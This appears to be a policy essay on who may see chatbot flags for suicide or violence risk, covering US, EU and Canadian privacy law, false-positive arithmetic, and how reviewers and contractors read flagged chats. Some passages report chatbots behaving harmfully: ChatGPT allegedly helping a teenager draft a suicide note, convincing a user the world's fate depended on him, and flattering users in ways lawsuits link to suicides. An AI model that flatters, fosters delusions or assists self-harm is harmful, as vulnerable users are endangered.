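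The Act also limits access inside the company to employees and contractors who need the data for the purpose the consumer agreed to, or to provide the service the consumer requested. Consumers can ask for a list of the third parties that received their data and have the data deleted. They can also sue, which makes Washington's law stronger than the FTC Act. Its main weakness for this purpose is the lack of an exception as clear as HIPAA's for a serious and imminent threat. It does allow companies to respond to illegal activity, which should cover a planned shooting. But suicide is not a crime, so a company that wants to call an ambulance for a user in Seattle has to rely on consent or on a generous reading of what the user requested.

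California's medical confidentiality law treats some mental health apps as healthcare providers and protects information about a user's "inferred or diagnosed" condition. It covers an app only if the app markets itself as facilitating mental health services, so it normally doesn't cover a general chatbot.

### State laws on chatbots

Utah made a similar choice in 2025 with a law on mental health chatbots. The law applies when the supplier claims that a chatbot can provide therapy or help manage a mental health condition, or when a reasonable person would believe that it can. The supplier may not sell or share identifiable health information or anything the user typed. There are exceptions for healthcare providers and health plans when the user agrees, and for contractors that help run the service. Fines can reach $2,500 for each violation. The law therefore limits who can receive data from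 an app marketed as a therapist. Whether it covers a general chatbot depends on what a reasonable person would believe, which a company can influence by printing "not a therapist" under the text box.

Other states have mostly regulated what a chatbot does. Kwesi and colleagues list Illinois and Nevada, which have banned AI from providing mental health treatment; New York, which requires notifications for companions that respond to emotion; and California, which requires suicide prevention protocols. In their view, these laws mainly target services that claim to treat mental health and the professionals who use them, so they largely don't address the use of general-purpose tools for emotional support.

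Coverage under California's companion chatbot law, in force since January 2026, depends on whether a system can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Some general chatbots can do both. Operators must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to crisis services, and from 2027 must report the number of those referrals each year. In practice, they need some way to detect such users, so the law encourages companies to flag them but does little to settle who may read the flags.

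### The Stored Communications Act

Congress passed the Stored Communications Act in 1986 to protect messages stored on other people's computers. According to the Congressional Research Service (2022), section 2702 bars two kinds of provider from knowingly disclosing the contents of users' communications to anyone unless an exception applies. The first kind is electronic communication services, which include email providers and social media platforms. The second is remote computing services, which store or process data for customers.

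An emergency exception lets a provider give contents to a government body if the provider believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury to any person requires disclosure without delay. "Any person" includes the user, so the exception covers suicide as well as violence. It covers disclosure only to government bodies, so the provider would need the user's consent or another exception to tell the user's sister or a crisis line run by a charity.

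The Act treats other customer records almost the opposite way. A provider may give them to private parties, but needs legal process, consent or an exception before it gives them to the government. The rules for a flag therefore depend on whether it is "contents" or just a record. The statute defines contents to include information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication, and the label "possible suicidal intent" seems clearly to fit that definition. The date a company paused an account looks more like an ordinary record.

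In an emergency, a company without the user's advance consent could send a flag to the police with less legal risk than to the user's sister, even though the sister may be the gentler choice and might get there first. Trusted contacts avoid this problem because the user has already agreed to the alert. Companies that want to rely on relatives in a crisis therefore have a good legal reason to ask users for names beforehand.

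All of this assumes that the Act covers chatbots. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that it does. For more than twenty years, courts have readily treated exchanges between a person and a website as electronic communications, even though a computer is on the other end. They have also treated search queries as contents. Chatbot prompts and replies look much the same. She adds that a federal agent cited the Act when applying for a warrant for ChatGPT records, which suggests that the government agrees, though she concedes that he may have copied his usual template. A panel described in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* also thought that many chatbots probably fall into both categories of provider. According to an article in Lawfare, a legal affairs site, the Act's drafters tried to make its definitions future-proof.

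The Act's text leaves some doubt about whether it protects chatbot conversations. In the copy published by Justia, the protection for remote computing applies only if the provider is not authorised to access contents for purposes other than storage or processing. Chatbot companies' terms often allow them to use chats for training and to review them for safety. A company that reads its users' messages to judge their state of mind may therefore fall outside the rule that would have stopped it from disclosing them. The other category has no such condition, but it protects only messages in "electronic storage", which the Act defines as temporary storage on the way to delivery or storage for backup. A chat history that users keep for years may not fit either part of that definition.

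Another problem is that the Act lets an intended recipient consent to disclosure. In an email, that is the person addressed. If a court decided that the intended recipient of a prompt is the company, the company could consent to its own disclosures, and the bar on disclosure would have very little effect. Pfefferkorn's comparison with websites shows that a prompt can be a communication, but it doesn't answer this objection.

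The courts have not settled whether the Act applies. *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 a federal judge in California found that OpenAI had failed to show that the Act applies to ChatGPT. The judge did not rule that it can never apply. Until a higher court decides, it is prudent for companies to treat flags and summaries as covered, since following the Act unnecessarily does them little harm.

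### Inferred health data in the European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bases its protections on the type of data rather than the type of organisation. It applies to companies anywhere in the world that offer services to people in the EU. Article 9 prohibits processing data concerning health, including mental health, unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. "Processing" covers almost everything a company can do with a record, including creating it.

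The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted "data concerning" sensitive matters broadly. In Case C-184/20, decided in 2022, it held that publishing information that reveals a sensitive fact indirectly, through comparison or deduction, counts as processing sensitive data. A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required certain people in publicly funded jobs to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission put the declarations online. The declarations did not state anyone's sexual orientation, but a reader could deduce it from the name of a spouse or partner.

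A suicide-risk flag is an easier case, because the company has already made the deduction and written it down. Two later rulings make it hard for the company to object that the flag is only a probability and is often wrong. In 2023, in a case about Meta, the Court held that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct. In 2024, it held that an order for medicines from an online pharmacy is health data even if the customer may have been buying for someone else. Article 9 probably also protects a novelist whose fictional suicide note triggers a classifier.

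A flag for planned violence may fall outside Article 9. Anger at a former employer is not a health condition, so the company might need only an ordinary legal basis, such as its legitimate interest in preventing harm. If the software writes "paranoid, possible violence", it has inferred something about the user's health, and Article 9 applies to at least that part. Companies can reduce their legal risk by recording what a user threatened and leaving out guesses about why.

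The vital interests exception allows processing that is necessary to protect someone's life, but only if the person the data concerns is "physically or legally incapable of giving consent". A user who has taken an overdose and stopped replying meets that condition, but one who is typing coherent sentences about wanting to die generally doesn't. A company can't assume incapacity just because it dislikes a user's decision. Psychosis is harder to judge, since a person can write fluently while being unable to understand what they are agreeing to. The exception doesn't cover routine scanning of millions of chats, because nearly all of the users could have been asked for consent.

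Scanning therefore needs another exception. One is explicit consent, which requires more than accepting the terms of service and which the user can withdraw, possibly when monitoring is most needed. The healthcare exception requires someone bound by professional secrecy to handle the data, which suits a clinic better than a technology company. The exception for substantial public interest needs a basis in EU or national law. The United Kingdom, which kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, has such a law for protecting children and adults at risk in some circumstances where asking for consent would not work. An EU country could pass something similar, and a company operating there should check whether it has.

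People in the EU can also find out more easily who has seen a flag. They can ask for a copy of their data and have errors corrected. In 2023 the Court ruled that a company must normally name the actual recipients, so a general description such as "trusted partners" is not enough. In another case that year, a Finnish bank customer asked which employees had looked at his account. The Court held that he was entitled to the dates and purposes of the searches, but not normally to the names of staff acting on the bank's instructions. By the same reasoning, a user could learn that a reviewer opened a chat on Tuesday to assess a suicide flag.

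The GDPR also requires an impact assessment before large-scale processing of health data begins. The company must describe what it will do and why, assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks to people, and explain how it will reduce them. If the remaining risk is high, it must consult the regulator. A useful assessment of monitoring would consider each recipient separately. The GDPR doesn't require companies to publish these assessments.

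### Canada's findings on sensitive chats

The *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, published on 6 May 2026, considered what chatbot users can reasonably expect. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada carried it out with the commissioners of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta. It examined GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models that ran ChatGPT when the investigation began in 2023. The relevant findings concern the use of chats to train these models. The investigators did not assess the scanning of chats for suicide or violence. OpenAI refused to let them examine its systems, so they relied on its written answers, staff interviews and their own tests of the product.

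Under guidelines that three of the four offices share, a company must generally get express consent if the information is sensitive, if people would not reasonably expect the use, or if the use creates a meaningful remaining risk of significant harm. OpenAI argued that users had consented by choosing to type, and pointed to its notice: "Don't share sensitive info. Chats may be reviewed and used to train our models." The investigators found that account holders saw this notice only once, when they created their account. People without an account saw it after they had sent their first message and received a reply, when they might already have shared sensitive information.

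The federal, British Columbian and Albertan commissioners concluded that OpenAI should have obtained express consent. A single notice would not stop people from sharing sensitive information, and many early users probably didn't understand that human trainers might read their chats. OpenAI had separated the chats from users' accounts and filtered out some identifying details, but the filter could miss opinions and characteristics that revealed, for example, a health condition. The commissioners also gave little weight to how few Canadians had opted out. People who don't know about a practice won't look for the setting that stops it, and until April 2024 anyone who used that setting had to give up their chat history.

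These arguments apply more strongly to monitoring than to training, because a flag must stay attached to an account to be useful and is sensitive by design. A notice that chats "may be reviewed" to train models also gives users no reason to expect an alert to their mother. But monitoring is easier to defend in one respect, because it can protect the user, whereas the commissioners found that training was not integral to the service. The findings therefore support clear and repeated notice of monitoring, but they don't establish that a company needs express consent for it.

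The regulators also disagreed about what should happen next. The federal office accepted that OpenAI may rely on implied consent for future models, given a better filter, promises of greater transparency and the public's growing familiarity with AI. Scassa (2026), a Canadian law professor, calls this implied consent close to "fantasy" in *Some Quick Thoughts on the Privacy Commissioners' Joint Report of Findings*. She thinks the office was trying to make up for the lack of a "legitimate interests" rule like the GDPR's, and she blames the outdated statute more than the commissioner. British Columbia and Alberta made no finding on the new measures. Quebec decided that account holders had received enough information but that people without accounts had not. It also found that OpenAI had broken a provincial rule requiring the most private settings by default.

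If expectations can change as a practice becomes familiar, monitoring may become easier to justify under Canadian federal law simply because companies keep doing it. Diamantis raised much the same objection to contextual integrity. Canada's federal privacy law lets a company disclose information without consent to someone who needs it because of an emergency that threatens a person's life, health or security. Unlike the American emergency exceptions, it requires the company to then inform the person whose information it disclosed, in writing and without delay, which lets them challenge any mistake behind the disclosure.

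A case in British Columbia is more closely related to monitoring. The province's privacy commissioner is investigating matters connected with the Tumbler Ridge shooting. OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review an order to produce documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

### One flag in three accounts

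Suppose three adults each type "I've finally worked out how to make it stop", and software marks each message "possible suicidal intent". A human then reads each conversation and finds that the person has described a method and set a time tonight. The first person uses a consumer chatbot in an American state with no health-data law of its own, the second uses an app from an American clinic, and the third uses a consumer chatbot in the EU. None has named a trusted contact.

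| Question | Consumer app, US | Clinic's app, US | Consumer app, EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which law matters most? | The FTC Act, and perhaps the Stored Communications Act | HIPAA | GDPR Article 9 |
| May someone call public emergency services? | Probably | Yes, if the clinic believes the threat is serious and imminent | Yes if the user can't consent; otherwise another exception is needed |
| May someone phone the user's sister? | Doubtful if the Stored Communications Act applies | Yes, if she could reasonably help | As for emergency services, if she is needed to save the user's life |
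| Can the user later see the flag? | Only if state law or company policy allows it | Usually | Usually |

The first user has the fewest rights. If the company keeps the flag for years and shows it to a product team, the main legal question is whether it had promised not to. If the same user lived in Seattle, Washington law would limit staff access to the flag and give the user a right to have it deleted, but it would also make the emergency call harder to justify legally.

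The clinic has the clearest permission to act, provided its own staff believe there is a threat. If a night-shift reviewer at the vendor reads the chat, the contract should specify whether that reviewer calls an ambulance or wakes the clinician on duty. If nobody has read the chat, all three organisations would struggle to justify alerting anyone outside.

For the third user, whether the vital-interests exception applies may change during the conversation. While they are replying lucidly, the company can ask whether it may call someone, and if they refuse, it can't use the exception just because it thinks they are wrong. If they write that they have taken the tablets and then stop answering, the exception applies, and the company can give their address to an ambulance service.

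## How often a flag is wrong

In the three cases above, a human had read the chat and found that the person was in danger. A flag that nobody has checked is much weaker evidence. Suicidal planning is rare among chatbot users, so even accurate software tends to produce more false alarms than correct flags.

### The arithmetic of rare events

Companies often quote sensitivity, the share of people at risk whom the software flags, and specificity, the share of people not at risk whom it does not flag. But anyone deciding who may see a flag needs the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who are at risk. This value depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common the risk is among all users.

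OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week about 0.15% of active users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The company warned that this base rate might change materially, and no newer public figure seems to have replaced it.

At a rate of 0.15%, 1,500 of every 1,000,000 weekly users show signs of suicidal planning and 998,500 don't. For this example, the software is assumed to have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%; these figures are not measurements of any company's system. The software flags 1,350 of the 1,500 and misses 150. It also flags 1% of everyone else, or 9,985 people. The predictive value is 1,350 out of 11,335, or about 12%, so roughly seven in every eight flagged people show no signs of suicidal planning.

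Catching every real case would raise the predictive value only to 13%. Raising specificity from 99% to 99.9% instead would cut the false flags to about 1,000 and raise the predictive value to about 57%.

Flags for rarer risks are wrong more often. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and under the original assumptions a flag for those signs would be right about 6% of the time. OpenAI's estimates don't cover violence against others. If one user in 100,000 were planning an attack (an invented figure), the same software would flag nine of the ten people planning attacks among a million users, along with 10,000 people who weren't.

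The 0.15% is uncertain for the same reason. In the example, the software flags 1.1% of users, so a company that counted its flags would get a figure more than seven times the true share. OpenAI acknowledges that small differences in measurement can change its numbers a lot, but it doesn't explain in the announcement how it corrected for false flags.

### What a reviewer adds, and what it costs

Suppose also that a reviewer reads one chat for each flagged person, keeps 90% of the correct flags and dismisses 95% of the false ones.

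| Per million weekly users | Software alone | Software, then a reviewer | Software with 99.9% specificity, then a reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 1,350 | 1,215 | 1,215 |
| False flags | 9,985 | 499 | 50 |
| Predictive value | 12% | 71% | 96% |
| People at risk whom the process misses | 150 | 285 | 285 |
| Private chats a person reads | 0 | 11,335 | About 2,350 |

Review makes poor flags fairly accurate. But each false flag a reviewer corrects is a private chat that a stranger has read, and the middle column has almost 10,000 of these. One reviewer in the Pulitzer Center's account of OpenAI's team felt she was reading people's diaries for a living. Under the same assumptions, a service with 100 million weekly users would produce more than a million chats to read every week, too many for a small team.

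The reviewer also never sees the chats of the 150 people the software missed, and dismisses correct flags for another 135. The actual result may be worse than the table shows, because a message that misleads the software might also mislead a tired reviewer.

The right-hand column shows why a company should improve its software before it hires more readers. One way is to add a second automated stage. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) compares a simple classifier with a cascade in which a larger model checks the candidates. The paper looks for psychologically risky chatbot replies, not users' states of mind. The cascade raised precision, another name for predictive value, from 65.6% to 96.6% and cut the share of replies flagged from 37.8% to 14.9%. The researchers checked only the replies the software had flagged, so these figures don't show how many real cases the second stage discarded.

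### What clinicians found in 20,000 real conversations

Some real measurements come from Ash, a chatbot that Slingshot AI built for mental health support. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 20,000 conversations from users who had agreed to share their data for research, half from September 2025 and half from December.

Ash has two safeguards. The chatbot can give out crisis numbers, and a separate classifier can show a banner. For the audit, another AI model checked each conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. When that model flagged a conversation that the classifier had not, two psychologists read it, and a third settled any disagreement.

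In September, a conversation counted as flagged if the AI judge flagged it in at least one of four runs. This produced 576 flagged conversations. The psychologists read the 276 that the classifier had missed and found no suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 231 of them. That was more reading than they could sustain, so for December the researchers required three flags out of four. This produced 224 flagged conversations, of which the psychologists had to read 68, and 33 of those were false alarms. The share of read conversations that contained real risk rose from 16% to 51%.

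Over both months, clinicians read 344 conversations and found nothing in 264 of them. That is a large intrusion on privacy. However, these were the conversations on which the two automated systems disagreed, and flags on which they agreed may well be right more often.

The threshold therefore depended on the workload of a few clinicians. This seems to have done little harm here. None of the 318 September conversations that the judge had flagged only once or twice involved Ash failing to offer crisis help. But the researchers know this only because they had used the looser threshold first, and a company that never reads conversations below its threshold can't tell what it is missing.

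The psychologists confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 80 conversations that the classifier had missed. The chatbot had given crisis resources in 77 of them. The other three concerned self-harm without suicidal intent: one user wrote an ambiguous "SH" at the end of a session, one promised to contact somebody but got no hotline number, and one calmed down during the chat and had received crisis resources a week earlier.

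To estimate the overall error rate, clinicians also read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing what the software had concluded. Six contained suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The AI judge had flagged all six, plus five of the 594 others, which gives a specificity of 99.2% and a predictive value of 54.5%. Because there were only six cases, the researchers' confidence interval for sensitivity is wide, from 54% to 100%. The same method gives an interval of about 23% to 83% for the predictive value.

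The figure also doesn't apply to a general chatbot. About 1% of the Ash conversations contained real risk, whereas OpenAI's estimate for its users is 0.15%. At that lower rate, only about 15% of an equally accurate judge's flags would be right. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI counts users with explicit signs of planning, while Stamatis and colleagues counted conversations with any suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Four of the study's six authors work for Slingshot AI, and people who volunteer their data may differ from those who don't.

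### The cases that never reach anyone

One Ash user invented a code in which shapes stood for self-harm and colours for the level of danger, with red meaning "about to do it". When the user later wrote only in code, the classifier flagged nothing, although the chatbot interpreted the code correctly and offered help. People who hide their meaning from others may unintentionally hide it from software too.

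Misses can also happen after explicit statements. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (October 2026) describes tests on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's. The testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating, and no alert reached the parent. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) gives a fuller count of two alerts across 450 prompts and reports that OpenAI disputes the findings. The tests can't establish why the alerts failed. The classifier may have missed the messages, a reviewer may have recognised the testers as adults posing as teenagers, or the account link may not have worked. Whatever the cause, the absence of an alert is not evidence that a child is safe.

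### Errors that an average hides

A single accuracy figure for all users can hide different errors for different groups. Xu and Hu (2026), in *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, gave two models the same social media posts in English and in Chinese translation and asked them to grade the writer's depression as minimal, mild, moderate or severe. GPT-4o was about equally accurate in both languages (44.6% in English and 43.3% in Chinese), but it underestimated severity only in Chinese for 43 posts and only in English for 11. The shift was largest for moderate and severe cases, and Qwen3 erred in the same direction. GPT-4o also overestimated severity for more posts in English, so a system with one threshold for everyone would be more likely to miss depression in Chinese speakers and to flag English speakers wrongly.

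In *Creating Multilingual Mental Health Dialogue Datasets* (2026), 60% of the small model Llama3-8B's errors in English stayed within the right severity level, compared with 33% in Hindi and 23% in Bengali. Another model was consistent across all the languages, so the gap isn't inevitable. These models are well behind today's best, and the gaps may have narrowed. The studies compared languages but not age groups, ethnicities or dialects. Similar differences could exist there without showing in a company's overall figure.

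Sensitivity alone can also mislead. Some of the models in *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) caught every caller at risk by flagging every call. About half of their flags were correct, because about half of the calls in the test came from callers at risk.

OpenAI's scores for its safety summaries have the same weakness. Across more than 4,000 internal evaluations, OpenAI reports an average of 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality. The factuality average could mean that most summaries contain a minor error or, if the lowest possible score is 1, that five in six are perfect and the sixth is completely wrong. OpenAI hasn't published the spread of scores, the kinds of error or who did the grading.

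The gap between the two scores is a little worrying. The notes are evidently better at being relevant to danger than at being accurate, and a false statement about danger does more harm than an irrelevant one. If a user only asked how many tablets are safe, a note that they have "been counting out tablets" is relevant, but it wrongly describes a person preparing to die. ChatGPT may then rely on that note in later chats, where the user's original words are no longer available to correct it.

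### Whether experts agree, and whether they can predict

All these error rates depend on someone's judgment of which flags were right. Clinicians largely agree on the narrow question of whether a conversation contains suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The psychologists who read the Ash chats gave the same answer 97% of the time. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), a psychologist and two counsellors or therapists rated each of 90 simulated conversations after training on shared criteria, and their ratings were generally consistent. The AI judge in that test tended to err towards "high potential for harm".

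Clinicians agree less on what a good response looks like. OpenAI's clinicians agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a ChatGPT reply was desirable. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies on eight scales after a joint 90-minute training session. Only about 27% of the variation in their scores reflected real differences between the replies. They disagreed most on replies about hallucinations and suicide. In 96% of the cases where one psychiatrist gave a reply 4 out of 5 for being clear about its limits, another gave it a 2.

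Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists disagreed because they had different priorities, not because they were careless. One looked first for anything that could hurt the user, another asked whether the user would go on to seek help, and the third put cultural context first. They were judging chatbots' replies, not users' danger, so the result doesn't directly measure how reviewers would handle flags. But a reviewer who has to choose between giving a helpline number and making a phone call makes a similar judgement. Reviewers can probably be trusted to dismiss the message about tinnitus, but what happens to a user who really is suicidal may depend more on which reviewer is on shift.

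Even with perfect agreement, nobody would know what the user will do. A meta-analysis cited by Jafari and colleagues pooled earlier studies and found that clinical judgement predicted suicide only marginally better than chance. Clinicians usually know the patient's history and can watch their face, while a reviewer has only text. The 12% in the worked example is the chance that a flagged person has shown signs of planning. The chance that they will attempt suicide that week is almost certainly much lower. But when a user has described a method and said "tonight", nobody has to infer the danger from risk factors.

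### The certainty each recipient needs

How certain a company should be before it passes a flag on depends on how much good it does by acting on a correct flag (G) and how much harm it does by acting on a false one (H). If p is the chance that the flag is right, acting does more good than harm on average only when p × G is greater than (1 − p) × H, which means that p must exceed H ÷ (G + H).

For a helpline banner, H is tiny. If a well-placed banner does fifty times as much good as a misplaced one does harm, the flag needs to be right only 2% of the time, and the unreviewed flag in the example easily passes. For a police visit, which can go badly, H might be half as large as G. The flag would then have to be right at least a third of the time, so the unreviewed flag fails and the reviewed one passes. These ratios are invented, but the general rule doesn't depend on them. A flag must be more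 likely to be right when its recipient can impose a more serious consequence.

G is the good that a call can be expected to do, which is less than the full value of a human life. Most people who are correctly flagged would not have died that night, the visit may not help those who would have, and some of them will be worse off for it. H also includes the loss of other users' trust. H is therefore not always small beside G, and the chance of saving a life doesn't justify a call on almost any flag, as some people would argue it does. A better objection is that someone who has overdosed may die while the company is making sure. The company should therefore make sure quickly, by having a person read the chat at once or by asking the user directly, and accept more doubt only when the user has stopped answering.

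OpenAI broadly follows the rule. A trained reviewer checks a flag before a parent gets an alert, and the company tells police only about threats it considers imminent and credible. It keeps its referral criteria flexible because a user planning violence may never mention a target, a weapon or a date. This flexibility is sensible, but it makes it harder to work out how often the referrals are right.

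A flag can be 96% reliable as evidence that someone mentioned suicide and still be poor evidence that they are in danger tonight. A recipient who sees only "possible suicidal intent" can't tell whether it refers to a mention or to danger, or whether it is an unreviewed score or a clinician's conclusion. When the company shares a flag externally, it should therefore state what has been established and whether a person has read the chat.

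## Deciding which staff and contractors may read flagged chats

A person should normally read a flagged chat before the company shares the flag with anyone outside. That person is a stranger to the user, so the company has to decide who may read flagged chats, how much they can open and what they may do with what they read.

In April 2026, OpenAI said that trained reviewers read flagged chats on secure systems, with limited access and a duty of confidentiality. It didn't say how many reviewers there are, how long they can open a chat or what limits their access, so outsiders can't check much of this. The Pulitzer Center describes an overstretched team that reads the most disturbing chats too late to help. Both accounts can be true, because reviewers can keep chats confidential and still read them days after the user was in danger.

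### Whether anyone needs to read the chat

A company could keep strangers from reading users' chats by having software do all the reading. This would remove the risk of reviewers gossiping about what they read, and software can run at any hour. If a user wrote "make it stop" after twenty messages about tinnitus, today's best models could also work out what the user meant, so much of the sorting no longer needs a person.

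Automation still leaves a record. Employees can search for the label, and a court can demand it, even if nobody ever opens the chat.

The usual argument for letting staff read flagged chats is that a person must check what the software flags. Adam Raine died at 16 in April 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* (Arshad, 2025) describes his parents' lawsuit, which alleges that the chatbot helped him write a suicide note and that OpenAI's systems had marked 377 messages as self-harm content. If so, the software detected the danger and nobody acted on it. When OpenAI described its human review that August, it mentioned only users who planned to harm others.

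Software can also miss a problem that nobody has set it up to detect. According to Khaleej Times, one of the first signs that ChatGPT was destabilising some users came in March 2025, when people emailed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders about their incredible conversations with it.

Neither case shows that a person should read every flagged chat. An automatic rule that ended the conversation after repeated flags might also have helped Raine, and the people who emailed Altman had chosen to tell him.

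To find out whether the software works in general, a company can read a sample of chats, preferably from users who have agreed to it, as the Ash researchers did. Sampling finds false alarms much more easily than misses. In the earlier example, the software missed 150 people among the roughly 989,000 it didn't flag, so a checker who picked users at random would have to read about 6,600 people's chats to find one of them. A company can look for misses less intrusively by reading chats that scored just below the threshold and by giving users and families an easy way to report a miss.

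A sample of chats can't show whether a particular user is in immediate danger, so someone still has to read that user's chat before the company phones a parent or the police. The company can show a helpline number without this review.

### Which staff should read

OpenAI trains its reviewers on its policies and protocols, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Policy training prepares reviewers to decide whether a user has broken a rule, but a suicidal user usually hasn't, and the reviewer has to judge how much danger the user is in. Reviewers without clinical training may escalate every mention of death, or close the case as soon as the user says they were joking.

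It makes more sense for trained generalists to read flagged chats first than for clinicians to read everything, because there are too few clinicians and it takes no clinical skill to recognise a conversation about tinnitus. A clinician on shift should be able to open the same chat within minutes, and should normally agree before the company tells anyone outside it about a suicidal user. When staff disagree, as OpenAI's did over the Tumbler Ridge account, one named person needs the authority to decide.

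Contractors can cover nights, extra languages and sudden increases in volume. In the worked example, software flagged 11,335 of every million weekly users. If each review takes five minutes, reviewing them would take about 945 hours a week, or 24 full-time reviewers. A service the size of ChatGPT would need more than 20,000 reviewers. With the more accurate software in that example, it would still need several thousand.

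Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports for the technology news site 404 Media that projects to improve OpenAI's models can include more than ten thousand contractors. AI companies can evidently find many readers, but his reporting is a good argument against giving flagged chats to such a workforce. One contractor told him that people lose their jobs "all the time" for having AI do their work. Another, who had worked on models for various companies, sometimes chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one.

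That contractor doubted that it made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating too. It could matter much more in safety review, because a reviewer who dismisses a suicide flag at random may be the only person who sees it. A company that uses contractors for this work should keep the group small and stable, and have someone else reread a share of the chats they dismiss.

Customer support staff don't need to see flags, but they need a way to pass a chat to someone who can see them. In May 2025 ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks that the fate of the world depended on him. Brooks later contacted OpenAI's support team repeatedly about this, and Futurism reports that the team's response didn't help. Engineers can do most of their work with invented chats, or with real ones from users who have agreed to share them.

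### How much of the conversation they should see

Reviewers who see only the flagged message learn the least about the user's private life, but they will misjudge many of the cases they were hired to catch. OpenAI's reviewers also see the surrounding context.

A delusion that grows over weeks may not be recognisable in any one message, so reviewers need context from the surrounding conversation. But they can't simply read everything. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analysed the transcripts of Brooks's chats with Brooks's permission. They run to more than a million words, which would take a reviewer about 67 hours to read at 250 words a minute.

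Access could therefore widen in steps. The reviewer would start with the flagged message and perhaps ten messages on either side, and give a reason to open more. Software can help by finding other relevant passages. Adler reports that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, so a reviewer could have gone from one flag to the next without reading the messages in between. An automated summary could also help the reviewer decide where to look, but it can misstate what the user wrote, so the reviewer should check the original words before acting on it.

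With stepped access, a reviewer in a hurry may stop too early and miss a user's reassuring explanation in a part of the chat they haven't opened. If the user seems to be in immediate danger, the reviewer should be able to open the whole chat right away and record the reason afterwards.

Pictures need a separate rule. Cox (2026), in *Humans Are Reading Copilot Prompts*, describes contractors who rate the images Microsoft's chatbot Copilot edits for users. One contractor told him that faces are "always uncensored". A safety reviewer may need to see the pills in a photograph but will seldom need to see the face of the person holding them, so the software could blur faces until the reviewer asks to see one.

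### Whether they should know who the user is

A first reviewer can usually judge a chat without knowing the user's name. The reviewer may need to know the user's country and whether the user is an adult, and a code number can link chats from the same account. If the case becomes an emergency, a second employee can look up the name and address. This split protects users from curious reviewers and prevents any one person from both deciding to send someone to a user's home and looking up the address. The handover takes time, so the second employee has to be on duty whenever the first reviewer is.

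Removing the username does not make a chat anonymous. Cox (2026) reports in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the chatbot's replies. The contractors never see usernames, but a "user memories summary" sometimes appears above the prompt, describing what the person has used ChatGPT for and, in some cases, where they may live.

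OpenAI told Cox that it first runs the conversations through a version of Privacy Filter, a model that detects and removes personal information. The company acknowledges that the filter can miss uncommon identifiers and ambiguous private references. For example, if a user mentions being the only vet on a small island, the filter could remove every name and the user would still be easy to identify.

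The filter can also remove details that safety reviewers need. If a user writes that they are standing on a particular bridge, rescuers may need its name to find them in time, though a contractor rating ChatGPT's tone would hardly miss it. Safety reviewers therefore need to be able to restore a hidden detail, and the system should record when they do.

### Reading for safety and reading to improve the model

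The contractors on Project Lily read the user's prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, and rate and critique several possible replies. Among other things, they are teaching ChatGPT to flatter users less and stop presenting itself as human. Cox notes that this work is separate from OpenAI's safety review. Anthropic confirmed to him that it also uses human review to improve its models.

A safety reviewer and a Lily contractor could read the same message, but under contextual integrity these would be two different information flows because the readers have different roles and terms of access.

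| | Safety review | Model improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Why this chat? | Something in it suggested danger | It is useful material for training |
| What does the reader decide? | Whether to help the user or protect someone else | Which reply is better |
| Who benefits? | This user, or a possible victim | Mostly future users and the company |
| Would another chat do? | No | Usually |
| What if the user refuses? | Someone may come to harm | The company uses a different chat |

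The last two rows matter most. A reviewer has to read a user's own chat to assess whether that user is in danger, so safety review can sometimes be necessary without consent. Model improvement rarely depends on any one person's chat, so the company can ask first and accept a refusal. According to Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, Anthropic has people review chats for this purpose only if the user has switched the setting on, and says it removes account identifiers first.

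There is a serious objection to separating safety review from model training. Several lawsuits partly blame an overly flattering version of ChatGPT for users' suicides, so contractors who train it to be less flattering may prevent more deaths than reviewers who read flagged chats one at a time. Those contractors may also need real conversations with suicidal people, because invented ones can miss how people write in a crisis. Safety review collects the chats that would be most useful for this training.

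That strongly supports asking users for permission, but only weakly supports proceeding without it. A company could invite people to donate a conversation some weeks after a crisis. Relying on volunteers would make the data somewhat less representative, but if people learn that what they write during a crisis is used for training without their permission, some will stop writing it.

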